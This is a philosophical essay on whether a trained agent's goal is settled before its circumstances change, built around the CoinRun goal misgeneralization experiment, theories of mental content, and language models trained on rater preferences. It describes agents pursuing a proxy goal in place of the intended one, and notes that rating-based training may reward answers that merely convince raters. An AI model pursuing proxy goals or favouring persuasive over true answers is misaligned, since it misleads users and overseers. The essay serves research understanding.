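# Whether a Trained AI System's Goal Has a Settled Content Before Its Circumstances Change

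## The question and the possible answers

Developers usually train a machine learning system until it behaves well, rather than writing a goal into it, and the behaviour can fit more than one goal. AI safety researchers distinguish the *intended goal*, which the designers want the system to acquire, from a *proxy goal*, a different goal that calls for the same or nearly the same behaviour in training. If circumstances later change so that the two goals call for different behaviour, the system may stay competent but act as if it pursued an unintended goal, a failure known as *goal misgeneralization*. Philosophers who study how mental states come to be about things would first ask whether there was any fact, before circumstances changed, about which goal the system had.

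### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play the video game CoinRun. A character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Software generates many different levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a route. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the attempt, and nothing else earns points. In the training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

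"Get the coin" and "go right" therefore predict the same behaviour in every training level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives this situation a formal name, *goal-environment ambiguity*. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at random places that the character could reach, so the two goals usually required different routes.

The agent is a neural network that takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs a probability for each possible move. Its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine which probabilities it outputs for each picture. The weights and the play both start out random. A training algorithm then runs the agent through many attempts, records the reward, and adjusts the weights slightly so that moves that led to more reward than expected become more probable. After enough rounds, the character reliably reaches the coin, and the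 researchers stop adjusting the weights.

Nobody tells the network what the points are for. The training algorithm uses only the points themselves, which are the same whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the right-hand end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of the weights can both do well on the training data and still differ on the test data. Which setting training produces depends on the network's built-in biases and on chance, including the random starting weights.

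Moving the coin is a case of *distribution shift*, a change between the situations a system met in training and those it meets later. A change of scenery would not matter here, because the two goals would still agree. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the kind of shift that does matter. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level therefore does not correct an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly. In a *proxy-distinguishing* shift, the share of levels that distinguish the goals rises from α in training to β in deployment.

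When the coin is always at the end, α is zero. A few exceptions may not help either, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than the shortfall from perfect performance that training tolerates, some policy that always pursues the proxy is still good enough.

### What a goal is about

The phrase "the agent's goal" suggests a *goal representation*, an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) say that a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their plainest illustration is PlaNet, an agent whose learned parts include one that predicts which state will follow from an action and another that predicts how much reward that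 state will bring. PlaNet uses these predictions to score many sequences of actions and favours those that score well. A researcher studying such an agent can point to the reward predictor and ask which outcomes it predicts will bring high reward.

The *content* of a state is what the state is about. For a goal representation, this is the outcome that would satisfy the goal. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) treats the goals of AI systems as counterparts of human desires, which are attitudes to propositions. The obvious candidates for the content of the coin agent's goal are the propositions that the character touches the coin and that the character reaches the right-hand end.

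*Content externalists* hold that the content of at least some states depends partly on things outside the system. Their best-known argument is a thought experiment in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. Putnam (1975) imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is not H2O but another compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knows the chemistry, a man on Earth and his exact double on Twin Earth both use the word "water". Putnam concludes that the first man's word applies to H2O and the second man's to XYZ, although nothing in their psychology differs.

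The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* recounts how other philosophers extended the argument from words to beliefs and desires. It also includes Donald Davidson's comparison with sunburn. A patch of red skin is sunburn only if the sun produced it, so two patches can match exactly even though only one is sunburn. Critics of the argument include Robert Cummins, who objects that understanding the nature of belief takes empirical research, which thought experiments cannot replace.

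The coin agent could also have a double, trained in a second laboratory on the same levels with the same random numbers. The programmers there award the 10 points for reaching the far right, and the coin is only decoration. The points arrive at the same moments, so the algorithm makes the same adjustments and the two trained networks are identical. An externalist can say that one has the goal of getting the coin and the other has the goal of reaching the end. Anyone who thinks that content depends only on what is inside the network has to say that their goals are the same.

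### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran straight past it. This would surprise anyone who expected them to fetch the coin. One natural answer is that their goal was "go right" all along and the training levels had hidden it.

That may be correct, but the surprise alone does not establish it. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, a paper on W. V. Quine by the philosopher A. W. Moore, distinguishes two cases in which incompatible accounts fit the evidence equally well. The choice between the accounts is *underdetermined* if some fact makes one true and the other false, and *indeterminate* if there is no such fact. Quine thought the choice between rival theories in natural science was underdetermined, and the choice between rival accounts of what a language's words refer to was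 indeterminate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his thesis about words as the claim that "nothing objective in the world" decides which translation is right.

Moore's cases are harder to resolve than the coin case because they involve accounts that no possible evidence could distinguish. A new level does produce new evidence in the coin case, but it is unclear what that evidence shows. The agent's weights stay the same when the coin moves, so how it would act in each new level was already determined when training ended, apart from any randomness in its choice of moves. The test reveals that behaviour. Concluding from it that the agent's "goal was to go right" also requires a theory of what determines a goal's content.

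The agent might, for instance, contain a state that responded to the coin, the wall and the position together at the end of a training level, without representing any one of them in particular. If the coin is then removed, the agent still has to do something, and whatever it does will look in hindsight as if it shows the goal the agent already had.

Philosophers of mind illustrate this problem with the example of a frog. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) discusses a version in which a frog snaps at a tiny dark metal ball sailing past. The frog made a mistake if it was after a fly, but not if it was after a small dark moving thing. It behaves the same way on either description, so an observer who did not expect it to eat metal has learned something about frogs, but not which description was right. Causal theories, on which a state is about what causes it, face a closely related difficulty.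 If foxes in bad light also set off the state that is supposed to mean "dog", proponents must explain why the state does not mean "dog or fox". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, no solution is generally accepted.

### Four answers

Four kinds of answer are available, and they disagree about which facts, if any, do the settling.

The training history may settle the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that on *teleosemantic* theories, a state's content depends on functions, and that most defenders take a thing's function to be what natural selection or a similar process selected it for. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that training is a kind of artificial selection, though it adjusts weights in the direction of improvement, whereas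 mutation is random. On this answer, the goal is already definite when the researchers move the coin. If the training history made the goal "get the coin", an agent that runs past the coin still has that goal but fails to achieve it.

Another possible answer is that the finished network's *dispositions* settle what its goal is, meaning what the network would do in all sorts of situations, including ones that never arise. How the weights came about then makes no difference. On this view, moving the coin reveals what the agent's goal already was. If the agent ignores the coin wherever it lies, getting the coin was never its goal, even when it got the coin every time.

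A stranger possibility is that later events settle what the goal was. How the agent acts after the shift, or how its trainers then correct it, would help make it the case that the agent had one goal rather than the other beforehand. The goal would still be open when the coin moves, and two identical copies of the network could turn out to have had different goals because of what people did with them next. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, opposes "backward-looking" theories that ground content in an agent's evolutionary or learning history, though a theory can be forward-looking without holding that actual later events settle content. Putnam's story does not support this answer, because he insists that "water" on Earth already applied to H2O in 1750 and that chemists later discovered this without changing what the word applied to.

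Finally, perhaps nothing settles which goal the agent had. Bergman, in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, argues for taking seriously the view that some representations have indeterminate content, and compares this indeterminacy with vagueness. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. If nothing settles the goal, researchers who move the coin learn how the agent behaves, but there is no fact about which of the two goals it had before.

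These answers can be combined. Indeterminacy comes in degrees, since the facts might rule out "get the coin" without settling which of the other candidates is correct. Langosco and colleagues mention a third candidate, "go to the tall wall", and Rajcic and Søgaard ask how anyone could tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a margin. Petersen has growing sympathy for Daniel Dennett's view that the frog's thought has no determinate content. Petersen also takes from Dennett the idea that the more ways a system has of sensing and responding to its surroundings, the fewer contents fit it. On this view, a simple game player might have no definite goal even though a more versatile agent would have one.

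### Labels, self-reports and a presupposition

Looking inside the network does not necessarily settle what its goal is. Researchers might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a coin is on the screen and label it "coin detector". But in the coin levels, the coin and the right-hand end always appear together, so if the label rests on those levels alone, the pattern could be a response to either. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, came close to reading a goal directly from a language model, using a probe that describes in plain words which step of a coding task the model is about to carry out. They could check the descriptions because their prompts listed the steps and different steps called for different code. Chalmers adds that an active concept does not amount to an aim. A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active may be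 representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to.

The other shortcut is to ask the system what its goal is. A language model can state its goal, and people ordinarily trust a sincere speaker largely about what they want. Twin Earth shows one limit of such a *self-report*. Both men in 1750 would say "I want water" with equal sincerity, but if Putnam and his successors are right, they would be reporting different desires.

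The question also presupposes that the network represents a goal. Unlike PlaNet, the coin agent has no separate reward predictor for choosing its moves, and Ngo and colleagues call it an important open question how far networks without explicit planning still plan towards represented goals. The agent might get through its levels by habit, jumping at gaps, dodging enemies and otherwise moving on. The definition of goal misgeneralization that Shah and colleagues use would still apply, because it requires only that behaviour be consistent with a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice that seemed to track their progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of where it was leading.

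Sen Sharma and colleagues note that some philosophers think having a goal requires representing it, while others attribute goals to a thermostat whatever is inside it. An agent that runs on habits also differs from one whose goal representation has indeterminate content. The habit-driven agent has no internal state whose content could be either the coin or the right-hand end, so we can ask which goal it has only if we think the right dispositions are enough for having a goal.

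## Whether the training history fixes the goal

The training history settles the coin agent's goal only if it favours one goal over the other, even though both required the same behaviour throughout training. Philosophers of mind have argued about a very similar problem since the 1980s, mostly using dogs, foxes and frogs as examples.

### Dogs, foxes and the learning period

Any theory on which a state is about whatever causes it has trouble explaining error. When a fox in bad light sets off a "dog" state, we want to call this a mistake, but if the state means "dog or fox", it is accurate. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because adding an "or" to the content turns any error into a success. Its best-known form comes from Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984).

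Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the same problem for machine learning. Some researchers have found that as models grow, different models arrange the same inputs in increasingly similar patterns, and concluded that the models are converging on one underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that these patterns are only correlations, and that a state that correlates with one thing also correlates with many others. The problem is worse in larger models because they have more possible accidental correlations.

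Fred Dretske answered by separating a period of learning from the period of use that follows it. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* puts his condition, a state represents that something is so if and only if it carries that information at the end of its learning period. A state carries the information that a dog is present only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability that a dog is present is 1. A teacher therefore holds the lessons in good light, with nothing blocking the view, so that only dogs set off the state. After the lessons, the state means "dog", and if a fox sets it off, the state misrepresents the fox as a dog.

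The coin levels do badly by this standard. Imagine that the network contains a state that becomes active as the end of a level comes into view. In training, given that state, the probability that a coin is ahead is 1, and so is the probability that the end wall is ahead. The state meets Dretske's condition for both. A careful teacher keeps foxes out of the classroom, whereas the coin levels in effect put a fox beside every dog. (The imagined state is also closer to a belief about what lies ahead than to a goal. Dretske's condition concerns states that carry information, and it takes a further step to get from what the agent detects to what it is after.)

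One of Fodor's two objections to the learning period, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories, is that learning has no clear end. A child uses "dog" rightly, then wrongly, then rightly again, and nobody can point to the moment when learning stopped and use began. Training a network seems to have a clearer end, since researchers stop adjusting the coin agent's weights at a definite step, but they may stop there only because its score is satisfactory. Language models also go through several rounds of training with different aims, and it is unclear which round should count. A similar problem arises in biology when an organ's use changes. Natural selection shaped the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors for flight, and some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines what its flippers are for. A developer could likewise say that only the latest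 round of training counts, but then a brief final round could change the meaning of a state that months of earlier training had built.

The other objection is more serious. A student trains only on dogs and graduates, and a minute later a fox walks by and sets off the student's "dog" state. Dretske wants to call this a mistake. But nothing about the student changed in that minute, so the fox would have set off the same state just before graduation. The student therefore graduated with a tendency to respond to dogs or foxes, and it was luck that no fox appeared during the lessons. We have as much reason to say that the student learned "dog or fox" as "dog", and if the student learned "dog or fox", responding to the fox isn't a mistake.

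The same argument works for the coin agent. If one level with the coin in the middle had been added to training just before the last adjustment to the weights, the agent would very probably have run past the coin, because its network was by then almost the same as the one that runs past the coin in the test.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects more generally that Dretske's learning period presupposes what it should explain, because a system can acquire the function of responding to a signal only if it already has the right kind of architecture. This objection concerns how anything comes to represent at all, so it does not help decide whether the agent's goal concerns coins or walls. Wu also places a more relevant condition on representation, which is that a mistake must count as a failure within the system's own organization, not just in an outside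 observer's judgement. During training, the algorithm adjusted the coin agent's weights when it missed a coin. Once the weights are frozen, nothing in the agent registers a miss.

### Whether a mistake would have been corrected

An obvious reply on Dretske's behalf is that if the fox had appeared before graduation, the teacher would have said "no, that's a fox", and the student would have adjusted. On this view, the student was being taught "dog" all along, even if no fox appeared during the lessons.

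One problem with this is that a correction that never happened had no effect on the student. It shows what the student would have learned from another lesson, not what the student had already learned. The other problem is that the correction depends on what the teacher has in mind. A teacher who was happy to group foxes with dogs would not have corrected the answer. Fodor objected that the whole approach is meant to explain how states come to be about things, but relies on a teacher whose thoughts are already about dogs.

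CoinRun has no teacher of that sort. Its code adds 10 points when the character touches the coin. If a level with a displaced coin had come up in training, running to the far end without touching the coin would have earned nothing. The programmers' intentions explain why they wrote the code, but what the code does is a physical fact about a machine. If they had mistakenly written code that rewarded reaching the wall, training would have favoured the wall, whatever they intended. So a coded reward function avoids Fodor's charge, at least in a simple game.

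The reward code only partly supports the reply, because the software that generated the levels was also code, and it always put the coin at the end. To imagine the correction, we have to keep the reward rule and change the level generator. One can defend this by saying that the reward drives the learning while the levels only supply situations in which it happens, but that already assumes a view about which parts of training determine the goal's content. The code also doesn't answer the objection that a correction which never happened left no trace. Researchers who retrain an agent on levels where the coin has been moved get a network with different weights, and its goal may be new.

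Many systems have no such code anyway. When developers train a language model on people's ratings, what would have counted as a mistake depends on what the raters would have disapproved of, so the standard again comes from a teacher. This might not matter to someone who only wants to know what an artificial system's goal is, not how aboutness arises in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we often read an artifact's function off its design. For example, a trackpad's function is to move the cursor because somebody designed it to do that. But if the designers' intentions settled the goal, every trained system would have the intended goal by definition. An agent that ran past every coin, or did something much worse, would always count as incompetent, never as pursuing a different goal. AI safety researchers do not believe this, which is why they distinguish intended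 goals from proxy goals.

### Selection of and selection for

The historical theorist can also appeal to the reward code, which is a firmer basis than corrections that never took place. In every successful training run the character both touched the coin and reached the right-hand end, but only touching the coin earned points.

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober drew a distinction that is useful here, between selection *of* and selection *for*. He illustrated it with a child's toy, a closed tube with horizontal partitions. Each partition has holes, and the holes get smaller towards the bottom of the tube. The balls inside come in different sizes, and balls of the same size have the same colour. The smallest are green. When a child shakes the tube, only the green balls reach the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls and *of* small balls,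 since they are the same balls. But there has been selection *for* smallness only, because the balls got through due to their size and would have fallen just as far if someone had painted them red.

In these terms, training on the coin levels was selection of networks that reach the coin and of networks that reach the end. It was selection for touching the coin in the original game, but selection for reaching the end in the second laboratory imagined earlier, where the programmers award the points for reaching the far right. The two trained networks are identical, so a theorist who takes this line has to accept that their goals differ because of what the points were awarded for. Some philosophers would hesitate to call training "selection" at all, since the algorithm adjusts a single network and nothing reproduces. Justin Garson, another philosopher of biology, argues for a looser notion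 of selection, which requires only that a process keep some things and discard others.

Fodor's later work cast doubt on whether "selection for" can do this in biology. Suppose some rabbits have neurons that fire when a dog appears and make the rabbit freeze, so that fewer dogs catch them. The neurons fire equally at things that merely look like dogs, so one could say that the rabbits survived because they were sensitive to dog-look-alikes. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, two leading teleosemanticists, reply that look-alikes do not eat rabbits. But Nicholas Agar objected that what matters is that the animal is a predator with certain characteristics, not that it is a dog. A similar problem can arise in the game. The code checks for contact between two objects, and the training algorithm receives a number, so it is unclear whether the selection was for touching a coin, for triggering the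 check or for raising the number.

There is also an important difference between going right and being green. A ball's colour did nothing to get it to the bottom of the tube, whereas going right is how the agent reached the coin. A common method called Q-learning shows how the reward spreads to such moves. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much future reward will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each move it shifts that estimate in the direction of the error

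R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best move in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Say γ is 0.9. The move that touches the coin earns 10 points, so its estimate climbs towards 10. The move before it earns nothing directly but leads to a situation worth 10, so its estimate climbs towards 9, and the one before that towards 8.1. Langosco and colleagues' agents learned by a different algorithm, but there too the credit reached the earlier moves, and in the coin levels those mostly went to the right.

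So training also selected for going right, because going right was one of the causes of the reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with antelopes. A change in the shape of their haemoglobin let them take up more oxygen, so they could graze on higher ground, where the pasture was richer. This made them healthier and more likely to survive. There was selection for all of these effects. Sober's distinction rules out properties that merely accompanied a cause, like greenness, but it does not determine which link in a chain of causes gives a state its content.

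### Frogs, bacteria and kimu

Teleosemantic theories differ mainly over which link to choose. Most of them allow that a trait can have a function because of what selection favoured in earlier traits of its kind, even if the trait cannot perform that function. The historical theorist needs this to say that an agent that never gets the coin is still trying to get it.

David Papineau's theory deals directly with desires. On his view, a desire's content is the effect it has the biological purpose of producing, which means that natural selection or individual learning favoured the desire because it produced that effect. With learning, the effect is a condition that counted as a reward. If the coin agent has anything like a desire, the theory seems to imply that the agent wants to touch the coin, because touching it earned the reward, and that it is pursuing its goal badly when it runs past a coin.

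Critics object that a desire has many effects. A desire for food leads to movements, then to eating, then to the uptake of nutrients, and finally to greater fitness, and selection favoured it for all of them. Papineau responds by picking the most immediate effect that the desire has as a single, unanalysed part of the system. This excludes the uptake of nutrients, but in the coin case it could reverse the result of his basic idea. Suppose one part of the network keeps the character heading right while other parts deal with jumps and enemies. The most immediate effect of that part is progress to the right, and touching the coin comes later, so the refinement would favour "go right". The network may also have no separate desires and beliefs. Papineau used to doubt that the states of such a creature have determinate content, but he has since given up that view.

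Dretske worried about a different kind of chain, which runs from the world into the creature. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so downwards, into sediment with little oxygen. Oxygen-rich water kills them. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do accurately. The bacteria detect safe sediment only through the field, so selection for detecting the sediment was also selection for detecting the field.

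A researcher who moves the coin is in much the same position as the person with the bar magnet. Dretske at one stage proposed that a creature's state has determinate content only if the creature can learn new ways of detecting the same thing, because then no fixed list of nearer signals could be what the state is about. A frozen network cannot learn new ways, so by this standard the coin agent's state is about neither the coin nor the end in particular. Dretske later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement. Under it, perceptual systems that work from birth could not misrepresent anything, which is an awkward result.

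To find out what a representation means, Millikan looks at how the system uses it. A frog's visual system produces a signal, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue consumes it. Millikan asks what had to be in front of the frog on past occasions when the tongue mechanism did its job and so helped frogs survive. It had to be frog food, so the signal means "frog food here", and a frog that snaps at a metal ball is in error. In the coin agent, a state becomes active near the end of a level, and the later layers that steer the character can be treated as its consumer. The movements those layers produced earned points in training because there was a coin ahead. The state therefore means "coin ahead", and it is false when the coin is somewhere else.

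Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to argue against Millikan's theory. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy being in that state, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red of the sunrise or the flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are no snorf in that direction, and no state of a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski finds this absurd, because the kimu would hurry towards a red flag even if it were in the middle of a crowd of snorf. They may also never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one.

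Millikan accepts this consequence. She says a tortoise can think that there is food over there, although nobody can see that something is nutritious. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red, though one can reply that wanting to see red is reason enough. Anyone predicting what the kimu will do next has a practical reason to side with Pietroski. We can predict that they will run to the flag, with disastrous results, if we assume they like red, but assuming they avoid snorf would lead us to predict the opposite unless we add that they are wrong about where the snorf are. The coin agent running to a bare wall resembles the kimu running to the flag. But the kimu cannot detect what they were selected for at all, while the agent may have detected the coin, which was on the screen at the end of every training level. Experiments are needed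 to find out how far the network responded to it.

Neander's theory implies that Pietroski is right about the kimu. On her view, a sensory system has the function of responding to certain things by going into certain states, and each state represents what the system has the function of responding to in that way. Selection can favour only a sensitivity that the system has. The frog's eyes and brain are sensitive to small, dark, moving things but not to nutritional value, so the frog sees something small, dark and moving. By the same reasoning, the kimu see red. If the coin agent's state responds to the wall or to the character's position, and the coin makes no difference to it, then the state represents the wall or the position. Only a small further inference is needed to conclude that the agent wants to go right.

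That step goes beyond Neander's theory, which she restricts to perception. The frog and kimu examples are also mainly about perception, and an animal can perceive one thing while wanting another. Somebody could combine Neander's account of perception with Papineau's account of desire and say that the agent detects the wall, wants the coin, and heads for the wall because that is where coins have always been. This might be the best description of an agent with one part that recognizes things and another that ranks outcomes, but it is much less clear that it fits a network that maps pixels directly to moves.

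In Nicholas Shea's theory, a system's tasks are the outcomes that it brings about reliably, from many starting points and in varied conditions, and that natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival has stabilized. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this to the frog. Frogs snap at little black things in general, but the habit was stabilized because those things were usually flies, or nutritious. Catching flies or food is therefore the frog's task, and the frog fails at it when it catches a pellet. By the same reasoning, touching the coin is the coin agent's task. Shea also accepts functions that come from design, and these give the coin agent the same task. A state that tracks the wall can still help with that task, because in training the wall was a good guide to the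 coin.

The theories disagree about whether content depends on what earned the reward or on what the network responds to, and neither approach guarantees an answer. In a hypothetical third laboratory, the code gives a reward only if the character touches a coin while standing at the far wall. Both conditions contribute to the reward, and the network might respond only to the combination. Selection has then not favoured "coin" over "end" in any sense relevant to these theories. One could say that the goal is a coin at the far wall, in which case it can't be achieved in a level where the coin has been moved elsewhere. Alternatively, one could accept that the content is indeterminate, as Bergman does for the frog.

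### From frogs to trained networks

Biological examples do not settle which trained systems have goals at all. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this too depends on how they learned. AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learns to answer "panda" when it is in an internal state that correlates with pandas, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. This makes it an agent by Dretske's criteria, but it does not seem to be pursuing anything. Its training compares each answer with the correct one, and its answers do not affect which image comes next. In reinforcement learning, each move affects what the system faces next, and training strengthens moves because of what they lead to. Butlin holds that this is what gives a whole system a goal, since its outputs can then be explained by how they tended to contribute to reward over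 an episode.

The coin agent qualifies, and on this account it remains an agent after its weights are frozen, because its moves still result from the right kind of process. Suppose someone recorded the coin agent's moves and trained another network to reproduce them, picture by picture. This copycat would play the same way, but Butlin would deny that it has a goal, because nothing in its own training depended on what its moves led to. Language models that have only learned to predict text do not qualify either, because their predictions in training do not affect what they read next.

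This account helps more with whether a system has a goal than with what the goal is. On this account, the agent's moves are better the more they promote reward, so in the original game getting the coin is success and reaching a bare wall is not. But the goal could equally be the points rather than the coin. Butlin also says that the account does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, so it should not be read as a theory of what the network represents.

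Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, address the choice between possible contents more directly. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that labels loan applicants "high risk" after training on old cases that a programmer, Pat, has labelled by hand. Pat mistakenly marks A, B and C as high risk, though they never defaulted. Cappelen and Dever ask whether the program's label means "high risk" or "high risk or one of A, B and C". They consider two rules, under which the label stands either for the property that all the cases with that label in fact share or for the property that Pat intended to mark.

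The coin game has no labels, but the rewarded runs can serve the same purpose. If the goal is whatever those runs have in common, it could be either the coin or the far right, because every run ended at both. If the goal is what the trainers intended, it is the coin, but this answer is open to Fodor's objection about the teacher. That objection matters less for Cappelen and Dever than for Fodor, since they are not trying to explain meaning in purely physical terms. They suggest choosing the theory of content that would give us, the interpreters, the most knowledge. This does not obviously settle the matter either, because we learn something about how the agent was made if we say that it wants the coin, and something about what it will do if we say that it wants to go right.

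They also ask whether what an AI system is for depends on what its designers intended, on whatever promotes something like the system's own survival, or on the purposes of the people and the machine taken together. They leave the choice open. The choice matters for the coin agent because developers who select networks by their training scores would keep one that runs to the right just as readily as one that looks for coins.

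Williams applies Shea's approach to language models and finds that different stages of training give them different tasks. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text. This training does not discourage the most likely continuation when it is false, so the model's task is to produce probable text. In later training, people compare the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. People can rank an answer lower because it is false or unhelpful, so being correct becomes part of the task.

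Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard and nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw". That answer is still a success if the model's task is only to predict text, because most people would write the same, but it is now a failure if later training has given the model the task of answering correctly. The model behaves the same way in either case, so we can tell only from its training history which description applies.

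The example has the same structure as a moved coin and is open to the same doubts. Raters prefer answers that seem correct to them, and the second model is only a stand-in for the raters. Whenever an answer was both true and convincing, training rewarded both qualities. To say that training selected for truth, we need to know that the ratings depended on whether the answers were true, and not merely on whether they seemed true. They probably did where raters checked the facts, but where raters could not check, the training may have favoured what convinced them.

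The historical theorist's case would be stronger if different histories usually left different marks on a network. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports 20 paired experiments in which networks received different training at first and the same training afterwards. Most pairs ended up behaving alike but kept a substantial difference in their internal representations, which persisted through 50,000 further updates on common data. So traces of a network's history often survive in its weights. But these differences need not be differences in content, since two networks might represent the same thing in different ways. Also, the agents from the two imaginary laboratories have different histories but no internal differences.

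### A duplicate without a history

The best-known objection to historical theories comes from a thought experiment by Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks home, chats with Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Standard teleosemantic theories imply that none of Swampman's organs has a function, because nothing selected them, and that none of his brain states is about anything, which most people find very hard to believe.

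Defenders have several replies. Millikan and Neander say the intuition is mistaken, just as it was a mistake in 1700, though a natural one, to think there could be water without H2O. Papineau replies that his theory is about what mental states are in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman does not refute it, even if he would have thoughts. Other philosophers give up the appeal to history. Bence Nanay, for example, ties a trait's function to what would contribute to the organism's fitness, whatever its past. Shea, whose response Landau and Keren recommend for AI, says that Swampman has no settled content at first but begins to acquire it as he deals with the world and learns from the results.

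A "swamp network" would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the coin agent's weights exactly. It differs from an ordinary copy, which owes its weights to the original's training and can plausibly inherit its history. Nobody will ever come across a swamp network, but the case still matters for theories on which a system's goals depend on its history. Butlin accepts that a swamp creature would not be an agent straight away, and the same should apply to a swamp network. Shea's response is of limited use while the network's weights stay frozen, because the network cannot learn from anything that happens. But Shea also counts contributions to a system's own persistence, so the network might still acquire a function if people kept it running because it played well.

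The swamp network would make the same moves as the trained agent in every level, including those with a displaced coin, so anyone deciding whether to rely on either would have to make the same predictions about both. If only the trained agent has the goal of getting the coin, that goal explains where its behaviour came from and gives us a standard for calling a run to the bare wall a failure, but it doesn't help us predict what the agent will do.

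## Whether the finished network's dispositions fix the goal

If we attribute goals to explain and predict behaviour, the trained coin agent and its swamp duplicate must have the same goal, regardless of their histories, because they behave the same way in every level. In that case, only the finished network's dispositions can determine what that goal is.

### What happens when the weights stop changing

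This view supports an argument that the goal was already definite before the coin moved. Once training ends, the network is a fixed mathematical function from pictures to probabilities of moves. The screen has a finite number of pixels and colours, so the function has a value for every picture the screen could show. Hardly any of these pictures came up in training. The rest include levels with the coin in the middle, with two coins or with none, and a vast number of screens of coloured static. The function has a value even for pictures the network is never shown, just as a sugar cube is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water.

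So on the last day of training, the agent was already disposed to run past a coin placed in the middle of a level. If dispositions settle the goal, the agent had its goal that day.

Language models may look like an exception, because they adapt during a conversation. A model whose prompt gives Einstein's and Gandhi's nationalities will often do better when asked for Marie Curie's. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein use this ability, known as in-context learning, to answer an argument that draws on the philosopher Grace Helton. Helton holds that a thing has a belief only if it can change that belief in response to evidence, which seems to rule out beliefs in a model with frozen weights. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model's temporary internal activity changes in response to evidence, even though its weights do not.

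In-context learning does not undermine the argument from frozen weights, because the conversation so far is part of the model's input, and the weights already fix how the model responds to every conversation that fits in its context window. If developers give the model a file for keeping notes, the file's contents become part of the input too. But the weights may fix responses that fit one goal after some conversations and a different goal after others, so a complete list of the model's responses does not by itself amount to a goal.

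### Dispositions to make mistakes

Saul Kripke raised the best-known objection to theories of this kind in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). His example is a person who has never added a number as large as 57. All of this person's past sums fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke asks what makes it true that the person meant addition rather than quaddition by "plus". The obvious answer is that the person would have said 125 if asked for 68 plus 57.

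Kripke objects that human dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before reaching the end of them, so there is no answer that the person would give. This is less of a problem for the coin agent, whose network has an output for every picture. But Kripke also points out that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who tends to forget to carry is disposed to get certain sums wrong even before anyone sets them. If people mean whatever function their answers fit, this person means some odd function other than addition and computes it perfectly. It doesn't help to say that the person would add correctly without the slips, because we can't tell which answers are slips unless we already know which function the person meant.

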